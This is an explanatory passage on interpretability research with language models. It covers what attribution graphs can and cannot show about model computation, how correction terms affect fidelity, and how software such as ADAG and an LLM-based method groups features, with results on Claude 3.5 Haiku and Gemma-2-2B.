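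A rule states when an output follows, so a reader can apply it to new inputs and measure its coverage. Even after grouping, a graph of this kind is not a rule set, because it shows only what contributed to one output on one prompt, and the next prompt may involve different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They also looked for connections that hold across prompts but found most of them hard to interpret, partly because many strong connections link features that are never active together.

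The graphs also don't show why the model attends to particular words. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally", but not that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". Skip-gram rules describe such reasons, so the two methods could complement each other.

Each graph includes correction terms that make its output match the model's exactly on that prompt, so this fidelity is not evidence that the explanation is right. Without the corrections, the best substitute for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the model on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts that the model got wrong or that were very easy for it. The researchers therefore suppressed features in the real model to check whether the effects matched the graph, and they usually did, at least roughly.

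Software can now do much of the grouping. *ADAG* (2026) clusters features that play similar roles but separates those with opposite effects on the output. Patel and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5 mini, group features from their descriptions. This cost about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph and $0.60 for one with around 585 features. They tested their method on Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion weights, using 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method found a group for the intermediate step (here, Texas) in 97 cases.

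On 15 graphs that people had already grouped, the software produced 8.3 groups on average, compared with 6.6 for the people. Another language model could identify which features belonged to a group at least as well from the software's groups as from the human ones, but this doesn't show that people would understand the model better. The software left well over half of the features in these graphs ungrouped, and on arithmetic problems its labels were too coarse to show how the model calculates.
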